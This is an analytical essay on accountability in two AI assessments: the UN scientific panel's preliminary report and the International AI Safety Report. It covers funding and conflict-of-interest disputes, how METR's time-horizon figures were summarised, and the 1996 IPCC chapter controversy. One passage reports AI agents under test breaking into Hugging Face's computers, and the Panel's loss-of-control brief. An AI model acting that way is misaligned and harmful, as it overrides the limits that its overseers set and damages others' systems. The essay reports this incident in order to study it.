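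Outsiders would have been most useful where members were assessing their own work. The references include publications by at least five members: Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf, Anna Korhonen, Tuka Alhanai and Sonia Livingstone. This is almost inevitable, because the General Assembly chose members for their expertise, and it would be silly to leave out a good study because its author sat on the Panel. But someone other than the author should decide how much weight the study deserves.

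While governments were still negotiating the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a different procedure, in which working groups would each write an annual report on their own area and update it six months later. The groups would publish their texts as preliminary drafts before anyone treated them as final, and the main committee would base its annual report on their findings. Readers could then have objected to a claim before it reached the version that governments use. The Panel's report is also "preliminary", but it went straight to the Global Dialogue.

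### Responsibility shared by forty people

The disclaimer makes the Panel responsible for the report's content and publication. It also states that the report represents "a broad consensus", that no member is expected to endorse every point, and that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Not unilateral" presumably means "not complete" here.

Forty named members have affirmed that they agree with most of the UN report. Their names are therefore stronger evidence of agreement than those in the International AI Safety Report, whose disclaimer commits nobody to its findings. However, the UN panel's members have not disclosed which parts of their report they agree with.

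The disclaimer doesn't show how many members reject any particular finding. Suppose the report has 200 findings and each of the 40 members rejects five. If the objections are spread evenly, every finding has one opponent and 39 supporters. If all 40 members reject the same five, those findings have no supporters, although each member still agrees with the other 195. A panel would presumably not publish findings that all its members reject, but 15 members might well dislike the same few sentences on, say, how likely people are to lose control of AI systems, and the disclaimer would still be true.

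This weakens the duty to explain. If a journalist asks about an embarrassing sentence, any of the 40 members can truthfully say they were never expected to endorse it, and the Panel as a body can answer only through its members.

The co-chairs speak for the report in public, but it is not always clear who else they are speaking for. The members undertook to weigh the evidence "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". In the UN press release for the launch, Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and to the human species "are too high". Many of her colleagues may share that opinion, but how much risk is too much depends on values as well as evidence, and it is unclear from the disclaimer whether she was speaking for five members or 39.

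The General Assembly at least has a way to question the co-chairs. Under the resolution, the Panel updates it up to twice a year in an "interactive dialogue". In an automatic UN transcript, Annalena Baerbock, as President of the Assembly, welcomes Bengio and Ressa to one such briefing. The International AI Safety Report's published rules include nothing comparable. A session with the whole Assembly suits questions about the Panel's priorities much better than questions about a reference, and the doctor in Addis Ababa would have to persuade her government to ask on her behalf.

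The members write that "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision" and that they will update the report progressively. That should make it easier to admit mistakes, because readers expect a preliminary report to change. But the members set out no procedure for handling errors, and neither do the 2024 rules for Bengio's report.

The consequences of a serious mistake would fall mainly on Bengio and Ressa, the best-known members of the panel. The other 38 members would each bear a small share, perhaps too small to make any of them reread a colleague's chapter.

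### What UN rules for experts on mission add

Members of the Panel have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", people who carry out a task for the organisation without joining its staff. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government "or other source". UN regulations for such experts also cover their conduct and accountability.

The promise is useful because it covers employers as well as governments. A technology company could not properly tell an employee on the Panel how to word a finding about its products, and an employee who obeyed would break a personal undertaking to the UN. The International AI Safety Report has no equivalent in its 2024 rules, although many of its advisers come from governments.

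The promise does much less about influence that needs no instructions. Someone who has worked at a company for ten years may sincerely share its view of which risks matter, without breaking the promise. The promise also doesn't help when an expert misreads a study in good faith. Such an expert may answer to the UN for his or her conduct, but that does not oblige anyone to answer a reader who asks whether the claim is true.

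### The dispute over independence

A week after the report's publication, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the Panel had not shown how it secures its independence. They consider independence from industry and independence from states separately, and find the report unclear about both.

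Tucker and colleagues' most concrete complaint is that the report discloses too little about the Panel's funding and its members' interests. The Panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The report does not disclose how much each gave, how much of it was cash, or whether any conditions came with it. It also contains no declarations of interest by individual members. Tucker and colleagues add that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel.

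The secretariat writes that without the donors the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities", so it matters how much each of the four gave. The Panel could perhaps have managed without any one of them if they gave equal shares, but a donor that paid for nearly everything could close the Panel by withdrawing its support. Publishing the four amounts would show how much the Panel depends on each donor, with no obvious harm to anyone.

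Individual declarations are more sensitive because they reveal people's private finances. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. The Umeå group wants the AI Panel to publish full declarations and also have a committee, with rules on when a member must withdraw. The committee seems more important, because publishing the fact that a member works for Microsoft, which readers could have looked up, does not keep that member out of a discussion of Microsoft.

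Their objection about disagreement is also largely fair. The Panel's task includes recording where scientists disagree, but Tucker and colleagues find a "smoothed broad consensus" instead. They ask for competing views side by side, with standard wording for how confident the Panel is in each. The report does end with seven areas in which the members "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". These include AI's effect on jobs and on the whole economy, where forecasts diverge because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt it. Readers can therefore learn where the evidence is insufficient, but much less about where the 40 members disagreed over the same evidence.

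The Umeå group overstates the point once, when it quotes the report as conceding that "no member endorses every point". The members wrote only that none is *expected* to, so it is possible, though unlikely, that all 40 do.

Tucker and colleagues also suspect that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflects the interests of the panel's most prominent members. The report does cover present-day harms, with chapters on human rights and child safety and a summary that mentions deepfakes, lost jobs and neglected languages. But the suspicion is difficult to judge from outside because it is not known how the members decided what to put first. The critics ask for an explanation of that decision, not for a different order.

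The critics find it unclear whether governments can filter the Panel's text, as they do when they approve IPCC summaries. The members state in the report that they "exercised full discretion" over its content, which partly answers this concern. Oweke's account of the negotiations also suggests independence from states, since the richer countries refused to allow governments a channel of influence. The Panel has less freedom over its timetable, because it has to report in time for the Global Dialogue whether or not it is ready.

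The secretariat's role is more troublesome. According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics, and they were unwilling to leave the work to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They preferred to draw on staff from all the UN bodies that deal with AI, which often compete for mandates and money. Rapporteurs from several agencies took part, but the Office coordinates the secretariat, and the report lists eight of its staff as well as the Under-Secretary-General in charge. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the scientific work and the Office, which has its own policies to promote.

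The ITU's case shows why a firewall might help. While two of its staff served as rapporteurs, the ITU was setting up a commission on AI whose members include the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic, as Common Dreams reported. Nothing suggests that this affected the rapporteurs. Publishing a description of their duties would remove the doubt and take very little effort.

The Panel does not appear to have replied directly to the Umeå researchers. The closest it has come is a statement in its FAQ, which it repeated in September, that the secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work". That addresses who directs the work, but it doesn't answer the questions about donors and declarations.

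Both critiques come from people who disclosed earlier involvement in the matter. Virginia Dignum, one of the Umeå researchers, belonged to the Advisory Body that recommended creating the Panel; she and her co-authors disclose this in a note under their article. Oweke's bloc had argued unsuccessfully for closer links with governments. Readers can take this involvement into account, but it doesn't make the critiques wrong.

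In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, made a more serious charge. The article alleged that the Panel has close links to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The acknowledgement reported in the headline could mean that an official admitted to a real conflict of interest, or only that members had declared interests as they are supposed to. The UN does not seem to have published a statement that settles which, and no other outlet appears to have confirmed the story, so it remains an allegation. The Panel could have answered much of it quickly if the amounts and the declarations had already been public.

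### The case for publishing quickly

It is hard to decide whether the Panel should have delayed its report to include what it left out. According to Oweke, an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years and a biodiversity assessment about three, and he thinks these long cycles allow such extensive review. An AI report that took three years would describe systems that nobody used any more. The Panel's members describe the same difficulty as a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may get it too late to use it.

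Missing the July session would also have left governments to hold their first discussion without the Panel and wait ten months for its findings, because the next Global Dialogue is in May 2027. In remarks that Euronews (2026) quoted, Guterres had promised them scientific insight that would let all countries take part "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity. A ministry with no AI specialists of its own needs an early report more than the American or British government does.

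Such a ministry is also the least likely to notice if the report is wrong. The Panel's members write that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Officials in those countries depend on the Panel almost completely, as a chapter lead depends on a specialist whose work she cannot follow. This is a reason to check more before publication, even if that makes the report shorter.

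The Panel probably could have published quickly and still had some outside review. Bengio's team got comments from five outsiders on its short update of October 2025. Giving two dozen specialists two weeks to read one chapter each would not have matched the IPCC's procedure, but they might have found the mistaken reference and any worse errors. Failing that, the Panel could have said on the first page that nobody outside had reviewed the text, which the word "preliminary" only implies.

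### Bengio's two reports

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Both bodies publish their members' names, and because the field is small he is probably not the only link between them, but he is by far the most important. In February 2026 he opened a session on the new edition of the International AI Safety Report, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). He spoke at another session as a member of the UN Panel, about how hard it is to reach scientific consensus on AI, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Why science metters in global AI governance*.

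Bengio has much less power on the Panel than over the International AI Safety Report, because the General Assembly picked the other members and he shares the chair with Ressa. The two also have different sources of funding. A civil servant who finds the same conclusion in both reports might reasonably think that two separate groups of experts had reached it.

The Panel sometimes reaches the same conclusion independently, but sometimes it is citing Bengio's other report, the International AI Safety Report. It cites that report for the claims that new training methods and greater computing power at the time of use are driving progress in AI, that existing instruments for governing AI are fragmented and insufficient, and for a claim about the misuse of open models. The Panel's agreement on these points adds no evidence, because it would repeat any error in the International AI Safety Report.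 The two reports also rely on some of the same outside studies, including a widely quoted measurement of how long a task AI systems can complete.

An assessment can still be a useful check on another that it cites if its writers are willing to contradict the other. If a member of the Panel discovered a serious mistake in the International AI Safety Report, Bengio would be solely responsible for the mistake while co-chairing the body that had to announce it. He might take the correction very well, since he has openly admitted that the pace of AI surprised him, but his colleagues might hesitate to bring it up. The Panel's duty of disclosure covers professional as well as financial interests, so it should cover his role in the other report, and a simple rule could have Ressa chair whenever the Panel discusses that report.

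How the two reports divide their subjects makes the problem slightly worse. Bengio dropped bias and privacy from the 2026 edition of his report partly because others, notably the UN Panel, would cover them. Governments therefore get two reports on frontier risks that Bengio helps to lead. The UN's report would have benefited from an independent check on bias and privacy, but his other team no longer provides one.

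### The September brief and the 2027 report

The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It covers an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members conclude that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents.

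They issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Oweke had pointed out in June that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that Guterres, in a statement the same day, encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes "to engage". As with the July report, the call for outsiders to take part came after the text was released.

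In October three of the Umeå researchers, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticized the Panel for treating the break-in mainly as a failure to give AI systems the right goals. In their view, it was a failure of corporate oversight. The Panel had not ignored that explanation. Its press release calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", but describes the way developers train agents as the graver concern. Experts can reasonably disagree about that ranking, and an early outside reviewer from a field such as corporate liability might have persuaded the members to explain it.

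Journalists with questions about the brief at least have two names to start with, which is an improvement. The press release quotes Bengio and another member, Qinghua Lu, an Australian specialist in AI engineering, on the brief's findings, and offers interviews with selected members.

More briefs are due, and the members have mentioned three possible subjects: the environment, child safety, and whether the instruments for governing AI work. On its *Preliminary Report* web page, the Panel promises consultations and engagement with the scientific community, and announces the next annual report for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The page does not include a timetable for reviewing a draft or identify who would choose the reviewers. In October, Tucker and colleagues were still complaining of the Panel's "structural opacity". The members will have ten months for the 2027 report instead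 of three, which is long enough to send it to outside reviewers and publish the replies.

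## One measurement followed from the evaluation to the summaries

Both assessments give governments figures on how fast AI agents are improving at long tasks, taken from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Bengio's team used it to show that agents can do some half-hour tasks, and the UN Panel used it to show that task length doubles every four to seven months, but neither named METR in the sentence making the claim.

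### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. To measure how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do it as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. When no such times exist for a task, METR usually relies on an estimate. AI agents then try each task several times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results.

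For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at any task length. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amounts to this:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has even odds of completing a two-hour task and four-to-one odds, or an 80% chance, of completing a 30-minute task. Its time horizon is therefore two hours at a 50% success rate and 30 minutes at an 80% success rate.

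METR attaches several warnings to the number. It measures how hard a task is rather than how long agents take, and they usually finish much faster than people do. The people METR times start each task with little context, like a new hire, so someone who already knew the project might need far less time. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and agents did worse on messier ones. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) adds that the margin of error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

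### "About half an hour"

The measure appears in at least six places in the two assessments. Bengio's team mostly cites the 2025 paper in which METR introduced it. The UN Panel got its chart through Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI.

| Place | Claim | Success rate given | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, "Key developments" | About half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year ago | "Reliably" | None |
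| Safety Report, section 1.1 | Doubling about every seven months | None | METR's 2025 paper |
| Safety Report, section 1.2 | Just over two hours, or 25 minutes | 50%, or 80% | METR's 2025 paper and one other |
| Safety Report, section 1.3 | 30 minutes, doubling every seven months | 80% | METR's 2025 paper; one passage adds another |
| UN report, summary | Doubling every four to seven months | None | "One study" |
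| UN report, section 3.1 | Doubling every 6.6 months, then every 4.6 | None | Epoch AI |

Many readers will read only "Key developments", a list at the front of the Safety Report. There, Bengio and colleagues write that agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour. In Section 1.3, "reliably" means that agents succeed about 80% of the time. Few employers would call a programmer reliable if they failed at one job in five. In the same section, the Safety Report warns that an 80% success rate is probably lower than many professional settings would require before an agent could work alone.

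The half-hour figure makes sense only with the 80% success rate attached. The word "some" is a partial defence of leaving the rate out, since there are surely half-hour tasks that agents always complete. But by that standard, half an hour is not a limit, because agents also reliably complete some two-hour tasks. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the OpenAI model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third.

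The source of "under 10 minutes" is less clear. Sections 1.2 and 1.3 do not give the earlier figure in their text, so the drafter may have read it off the chart in section 1.3. The figure is at least plausible, because a horizon that doubles every seven months and is now 30 minutes would have been about nine minutes a year ago.

The summary omits other caveats. In section 1.3, Bengio and colleagues explain that the tasks are well specified and lack "messy" features such as incomplete information, which may exaggerate progress. The summary also leaves out METR's margin of error, but so does the text of section 1.3, so the summary's drafter could not have taken it from there. A summary has to leave things out, but writing "about 80% of the time" instead of "reliably" would have added four or five words.

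### "Every four to seven months"

In its summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites "one study" of "certain software tasks" for the doubling. The word "certain" appropriately limits the claim, but the summary gives no reference. A determined reader could trace the study to METR through section 3.1, where the Panel cites METR's results page for the claim that progress may be accelerating and prints the chart from Epoch AI.

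In the chart, METR's time horizons double every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months since October 2024, which would round to five to seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is a closer match. It gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, which METR rounds to seven months, and 131 days since 2023, a little over four months. An earlier version of METR's data gave 109 days since 2024, which also rounds to four months. Only the member or drafter who wrote the sentence could say which pair of figures it was based on.

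In each of these pairs, the two numbers describe different periods. Seven months is the long-run pace and four is the recent one. A minister who sees "four to seven months" will probably read it as a margin of error and settle on five and a half, which fits neither period. The Panel may have thought it too early to tell whether the faster pace would last. That is a reasonable view, and the METR employee who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* had the same doubt, but the Panel's readers needed to know about that uncertainty.

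The range is also much wider than it looks, because doublings compound. Over 24 months, a horizon that doubles every four months doubles six times and grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold. Starting from half an hour, the first would reach tasks of 32 hours, or four working days, and the second tasks of about five and a half hours. METR's fastest estimate, a doubling every 89 days since 2024, is outside the Panel's range and would multiply the horizon by about 300 over the same 24 months.

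Bengio's team used only the slower pace when it projected that agents could do tasks lasting several days by 2030. Doubling every seven months from early 2026 to early 2030 turns half an hour into about seven working days, while doubling every four months turns it into some 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. A government that planned around this report would therefore expect agents to handle much shorter tasks in 2030 than a government that used the fast end of the other report.

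The Panel then writes that, at this rate, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The missing success rate matters a great deal here because the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon, though METR says the two have grown at similar rates. In March 2026, METR estimated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at 12 hours for 50% success and a little over one hour for 80%. If the Panel's range holds, the 50% horizon would reach a 40-hour week in seven to 12 months, and the 80% horizon in 20 months to three years.

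### METR's revisions and who used them

On 29 January 2026, five days before the Safety Report came out, METR published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. It had expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest have estimated ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, so part of the change came from the choice of tasks.

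The Safety Report's "seven months" therefore still held after the revision, but its "just over two hours" did not. The latter matches METR's original estimate of 138 minutes for GPT-5, which the revision raised by 55% to 214 minutes. Even before the revision, the two-hour figure was out of date as a description of "the most capable systems", because METR had added Claude Opus 4.5, which it originally estimated at nearly five hours, to its results page on 19 December.

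Bengio's team can hardly be blamed for missing a revision in the last week, when the text was presumably final. But it could have added a note at the front, as Bengio did for OpenAI's o3 results in the first edition. Readers would then have known that the half-hour figure, too, was probably low by the time they saw it.

The second revision, on 3 March, corrected a mistake in how METR fitted its curves of success rate against task length. The procedure had penalized steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, so their success rate falls to 50% only near the longest ones, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

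The same mistake had made the 80% horizons too short, and the Safety Report's half hour is an 80% figure. A reader who lowered the half hour to 24 minutes after hearing that METR had cut its results by up to 20% would have changed it in the wrong direction. The reader could not have known this without the success rate in the summary.

METR then ran short of long tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning few tasks were left that the best models could not do. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

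The UN Panel cites that page with the date 8 May 2026, so whoever added the reference had opened a version that included both revisions and, very probably, the new notice. But the Panel does not mention the notice in its summary or in section 3.1. Its chart also looks older than the cited page, because the scale is labelled only up to four hours, while METR had credited Opus 4.6 with about 12 hours by March. The notice matters for the Panel's sentence about "days or weeks" of work, because METR cannot yet reliably measure tasks of that length.

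Neither body seems to have changed its text since.

### Who could explain, correct or notice

METR has explained in some detail how it timed the tasks and fitted the curve. It also corrects its own figures promptly. It recorded the change of 3 March in a dated log on its results page, and 17 days later it published a post with the formula and the effects. It cannot, however, correct a figure that has been copied into someone else's report.

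Even METR has to take some things on trust. When it left out the publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model might have seen those tasks in training, so METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on them. Simple checks also found no sign that the model had memorised the main group of tasks behind the difference. METR suspects that the gap only shows how much a few tasks can change the result. Still, in Hardwig's terms, the chain of dependence starts with the developer, one step before METR.

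METR publishes its code and data, which helps outsiders find weaknesses in its work. *How to game the METR plot* used them to show that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, the margins of error are too wide to separate GPT-4 from a clearly better model that came out 15 months later. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected to contrived tasks and to a small, biased sample of human testers. Readers of the two assessments often cannot see the evidence for themselves, as these critics could.

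The section writer can explain why she chose METR's study and which success rate she used. If she still follows the subject, she is also the person most likely to notice when METR changes a figure, but after publication she can only tell the Chair or the secretariat.

The chapter lead sees all the sections together. Section 1.2 gives the 80% horizon as 25 minutes and section 1.3 gives it as 30, perhaps because one writer rounded or used a newer model. The difference is harmless, but only someone who reads both sections closely will notice it. The chapter lead could have changed either figure before the text went to the Chair, and could explain why both stayed in.

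Probably only the drafter of "Key developments" can say how 80% became "reliably". The drafter is unlikely to notice the problem, since the word must have seemed accurate at the time. A section writer would notice it quickly if somebody asked her to check the summary against her own text, but the published account of the review does not mention such a check.

METR might have noticed too, but it was not among the organisations that reviewed the draft. Those included Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models METR tests. Someone from METR may be among the informal reviewers, whose employers are not listed. The informal reviewers do include Jean-Stanislas Denain, who later co-wrote an Epoch AI article on whether AI progress had sped up. If he saw section 1.3, he was well placed to judge whether seven months was still the right figure.

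Nobody below the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, can correct the published Safety Report. He would easily understand METR's formula, but he is unlikely to check one adverb against section 1.3 unless someone points it out. He would also have to ask the person who drafted the sentence before he could explain it.

At the UN, the 40 members could correct the sentence as a body. Any members who worked on section 3.1 could probably explain it, but the report does not identify them. A reader who noticed the chart's age could write to the secretariat, which did not choose the chart's data. Epoch AI could explain the chart but has no say over the report.

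### Evidence from developers and groups close to them

The Panel warns in section 2.1 that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that without independent assessment the public has to rely on the companies' goodwill. Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå researchers, object that the Panel bases its own claims about capabilities on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", and give the doubling time as one example. They argue that a panel which considers self-assessment a structural weakness should explain how it corrects for it.

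METR sells no models, sets its own tasks, hires its own human testers and checks the agents' successes for cheating, so "developer-produced" does not describe it. A company could not simply give its own model a longer time horizon. The doubling time, which Tucker and colleagues also call a forecast, is a trend fitted to past results. The Panel made the forecast itself, in its sentence about days and weeks.

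"Developer-adjacent" is a fairer description, because METR needs the companies' cooperation to test models before release, and it had to ask Anthropic what was in its training data. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has some reason to stay on good terms with them. There is no sign that this affected the time horizons. It is also hard to guess which way a bias would run, because a long time horizon is good advertising for a model but also evidence that the model could be dangerous.

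The best reply to the objection is that little other evidence exists. The Panel points out that tests in which agents carry out real tasks cost far more to build than a quiz, and that few organisations have invested enough in them. METR has human completion times for only five of its longest tasks. If a panel had refused all evidence from developers and organisations close to them, it could have told governments very little about what the newest agents can do.

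This justifies using METR's figures, but not leaving out where they came from. Stating the source is the more modest part of what Tucker and colleagues ask for. Bengio's team does slightly better, because it puts an asterisk on some of its references, apparently those from AI companies. Its reference to METR's paper has no asterisk, and in "Key developments" the half-hour figure has no reference at all.

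The Panel could have answered most of the objection in the sentence by writing that METR, an outside evaluator, estimates that the length of software tasks that agents complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2023. This is hardly longer than what the Panel published, and readers who doubted it would know whom to ask.

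## The 1996 dispute over a climate chapter and the creation of review editors

Readers of the two AI assessments cannot find out who wrote the sentences about METR's time horizon. Climate assessments name each chapter's authors, so a critic who objects to a passage knows roughly whom to blame. In June 1996 a physicist wrote in The Wall Street Journal that someone had improperly rewritten a chapter of the latest climate report, and that the chapter's lead author must presumably take most of the responsibility. The dispute lasted all summer and led to a new role, the review editor.

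The report came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. Its members are governments. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate Change Assessments* describes how the IPCC worked in 2010. Representatives of 194 governments agreed on the scope of each assessment, elected its scientific leaders, nominated authors and approved the summaries. More than a thousand scientists carried out the assessments as volunteers. They worked in three groups, of which Working Group I covered the physical science of climate.

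### How the IPCC divides the work

The IPCC (2013) describes each role in Annex 1 of its procedures for preparing reports. Lead authors are responsible for producing designated sections. They need not write all the text, but they must be able to turn many experts' contributions into a sound account of the literature. They must also record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Coordinating lead authors have the same duties and take overall responsibility for a major part of the report, in practice a chapter. They make sure that its sections arrive on time and that the authors deal coherently with questions that span several sections.

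Contributing authors send in text, graphs or data, which the lead authors may edit or merge. Expert reviewers comment on the draft's accuracy, completeness and balance. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who make sure the authors give every substantive comment "appropriate consideration".

The IPCC's procedures state that the "content of the authored chapters is the responsibility of the Lead Authors", subject to acceptance by governments. If a contributing author supplies a faulty graph, the lead authors who used it have to answer for it. The rules of the International AI Safety Report instead make the Chair alone responsible. One advantage of the IPCC's arrangement is that lead authors know the studies and can usually explain the text. However, it also leaves a few scientists exposed if their chapter becomes politically inconvenient.

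### Two rounds of review, then the governments

The first draft goes to experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment. The authors revise it and send the new draft to governments and experts together. Each government returns a single set of comments. The lead authors then consult the review editors as they prepare the final draft.

The leaders of the working group draft a separate Summary for Policymakers, which goes out for review alongside the second draft of the chapters. Governments comment on it once more in writing. Their representatives then meet in a plenary session, which every member government may attend, and go through the summary line by line until they agree on all of it. The coordinating lead authors attend to keep it consistent with their chapters.

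Governments "approve" the summary in this way, but they only "accept" the chapters it summarizes. By accepting a chapter, they declare that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject, though they have not discussed each line. The full report must state on its cover that the working group accepted it but did not approve it in detail.

The 1993 rules, which applied to the disputed report, already distinguished approval from acceptance. Those rules were shorter, and there were no review editors.

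### What Santer changed

Chapter 8 of the 1995 report assessed whether the climate had changed more than natural variation could explain, and whether human activity was a cause. Benjamin Santer, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the chapter, with three other lead authors. It was the most controversial of the 11 chapters from Working Group I.

Delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid from 27 to 29 November 1995. They accepted the chapters and approved a summary stating that the balance of evidence suggests a "discernible human influence on global climate". Santer told Physics Today that he then spent two days in a hotel room in England, going through the comments that had arrived since the draft of 9 October and revising the chapter. He said he had delivered the changes before the full IPCC met in Rome on 11 December to accept the whole report.

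When the printed report became available the following spring, the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for the energy industry, compared the chapter with the October draft. The group's *The IPCC* (1996) lists the differences and accuses the IPCC of "cleansing" the science. The table gives four of its examples.

| Subject | October 1995 draft | Published chapter |
|---|---|---|
| When scientists will identify a human effect | The best answer is "We do not know" | Sentence removed |
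| Whether attribution is already certain | "Few if any" would call it "unambiguous" | "Few" would call it "completely unambiguous" |
| Uncertainty about the influence of sulphate particles | Studies of climate patterns had "not attempted" to account for it | Such work "is now beginning" |
| Size of the human effect | No study has measured it | Studies of climate patterns have not measured it, but it need not be negligible |

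The largest deletion was a "Concluding Summary" at the end of the chapter. It had stated that no study had yet positively attributed all or part of the observed change to human causes.

These examples come from a hostile source that chose the ones that looked worst. Even so, all four changes make the case for human influence sound a little stronger. The journal Nature, which considered the Coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, also thought the revision might have produced a "subtle shift" in favour of the report's conclusions.

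The published chapter still said that nobody had measured the size of the human effect, and the famous sentence in the summary came after several lines on the limits of the evidence. A policymaker who read either version would have learned that scientists increasingly suspected a human influence but could not yet prove it.

### The accusation and the replies

Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, brought the Coalition's charges to a wide public. Seitz (1996) wrote in *A Major Deception on Global Warming* that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He said that more than 15 sections of chapter 8 had changed, and that nothing in the IPCC's rules permitted anyone to alter a report after scientists and governments had accepted it. He thought governments should look elsewhere for advice if the IPCC could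 not follow its own procedures.

Seitz quoted three deleted passages, one of which is misleading out of context. It reads as if no study in the chapter had shown clear evidence that greenhouse gases caused the observed changes. According to the Coalition's own analysis, the sentence referred to a group of studies that had considered carbon dioxide without sulphate particles, which cool the climate. Newer studies included both, and their results matched the observed pattern of warming much better. The sentence was a fair description of the older studies, but Seitz's readers could not tell that it described only those.

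Santer replied on 25 June in a letter that 40 other scientists also signed. The full text is in *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), in which the American Meteorological Society and UCAR defended him. The signers wrote that the changes responded to written comments from governments, individual scientists and campaign groups, and to points that delegates had raised in Madrid. They pointed out that the October draft had reached the same conclusion (that the results "point towards a human influence on climate") and that about a fifth of the published chapter dealt with uncertainties. They added that IPCC procedures had required the changes.

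The IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, and the two heads of Working Group I, John Houghton and Luiz Gylvan Meira Filho, also sent a letter, explaining that Seitz had mistaken the October draft for the final version. The delegates at the Madrid plenary had accepted the chapters on condition that the lead authors revise them in light of the discussion. Their best evidence was a comment the United States government had written before the meeting, which asked that the authors "modify their text in an appropriate manner following discussion in Madrid".

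Santer's critics did not claim that he had changed the approved summary, which would have been a clear breach of the rules. Edwards (2022), in *Peer Review*, is confusing on this point, writing first that Santer put the "discernible" sentence into both the chapter and the summary after Madrid, and then that the delegates approved its wording in Madrid. Bolin and his colleagues stated in 1996 that the delegates had approved the sentence in Madrid, which is almost certainly true of the summary.

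### Whether the changes broke the rules

The most careful test of the charge is by Paul Edwards, who studies the history of climate science, and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider. Schneider was not neutral, since he had helped redraft the passages on human influence in Madrid and by his own account had signed Santer's letter. *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) concludes that the 1993 rules "neither allow nor prohibit" changes to a chapter after governments have accepted it, which is awkward for both sides.

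Seitz was therefore right that no rule permitted the changes, though none forbade them. Santer's side also overstated its case, because the rules required authors to respond to comments but set no point at which they had to stop. As Edwards and Schneider put it, the IPCC had no "closure mechanism" for accepted chapters.

They think Santer had good reasons to believe he was doing what the IPCC expected. The leaders of each working group had wide discretion over how authors should handle comments, and Houghton had authorised the changes. Governments had accepted the chapter without approving its wording, so they had presumably not meant to rule out all further changes. No member government ever supported the complaint, not even Saudi Arabia, which had led the opposition to the chapter in Madrid and would have had every reason to protest.

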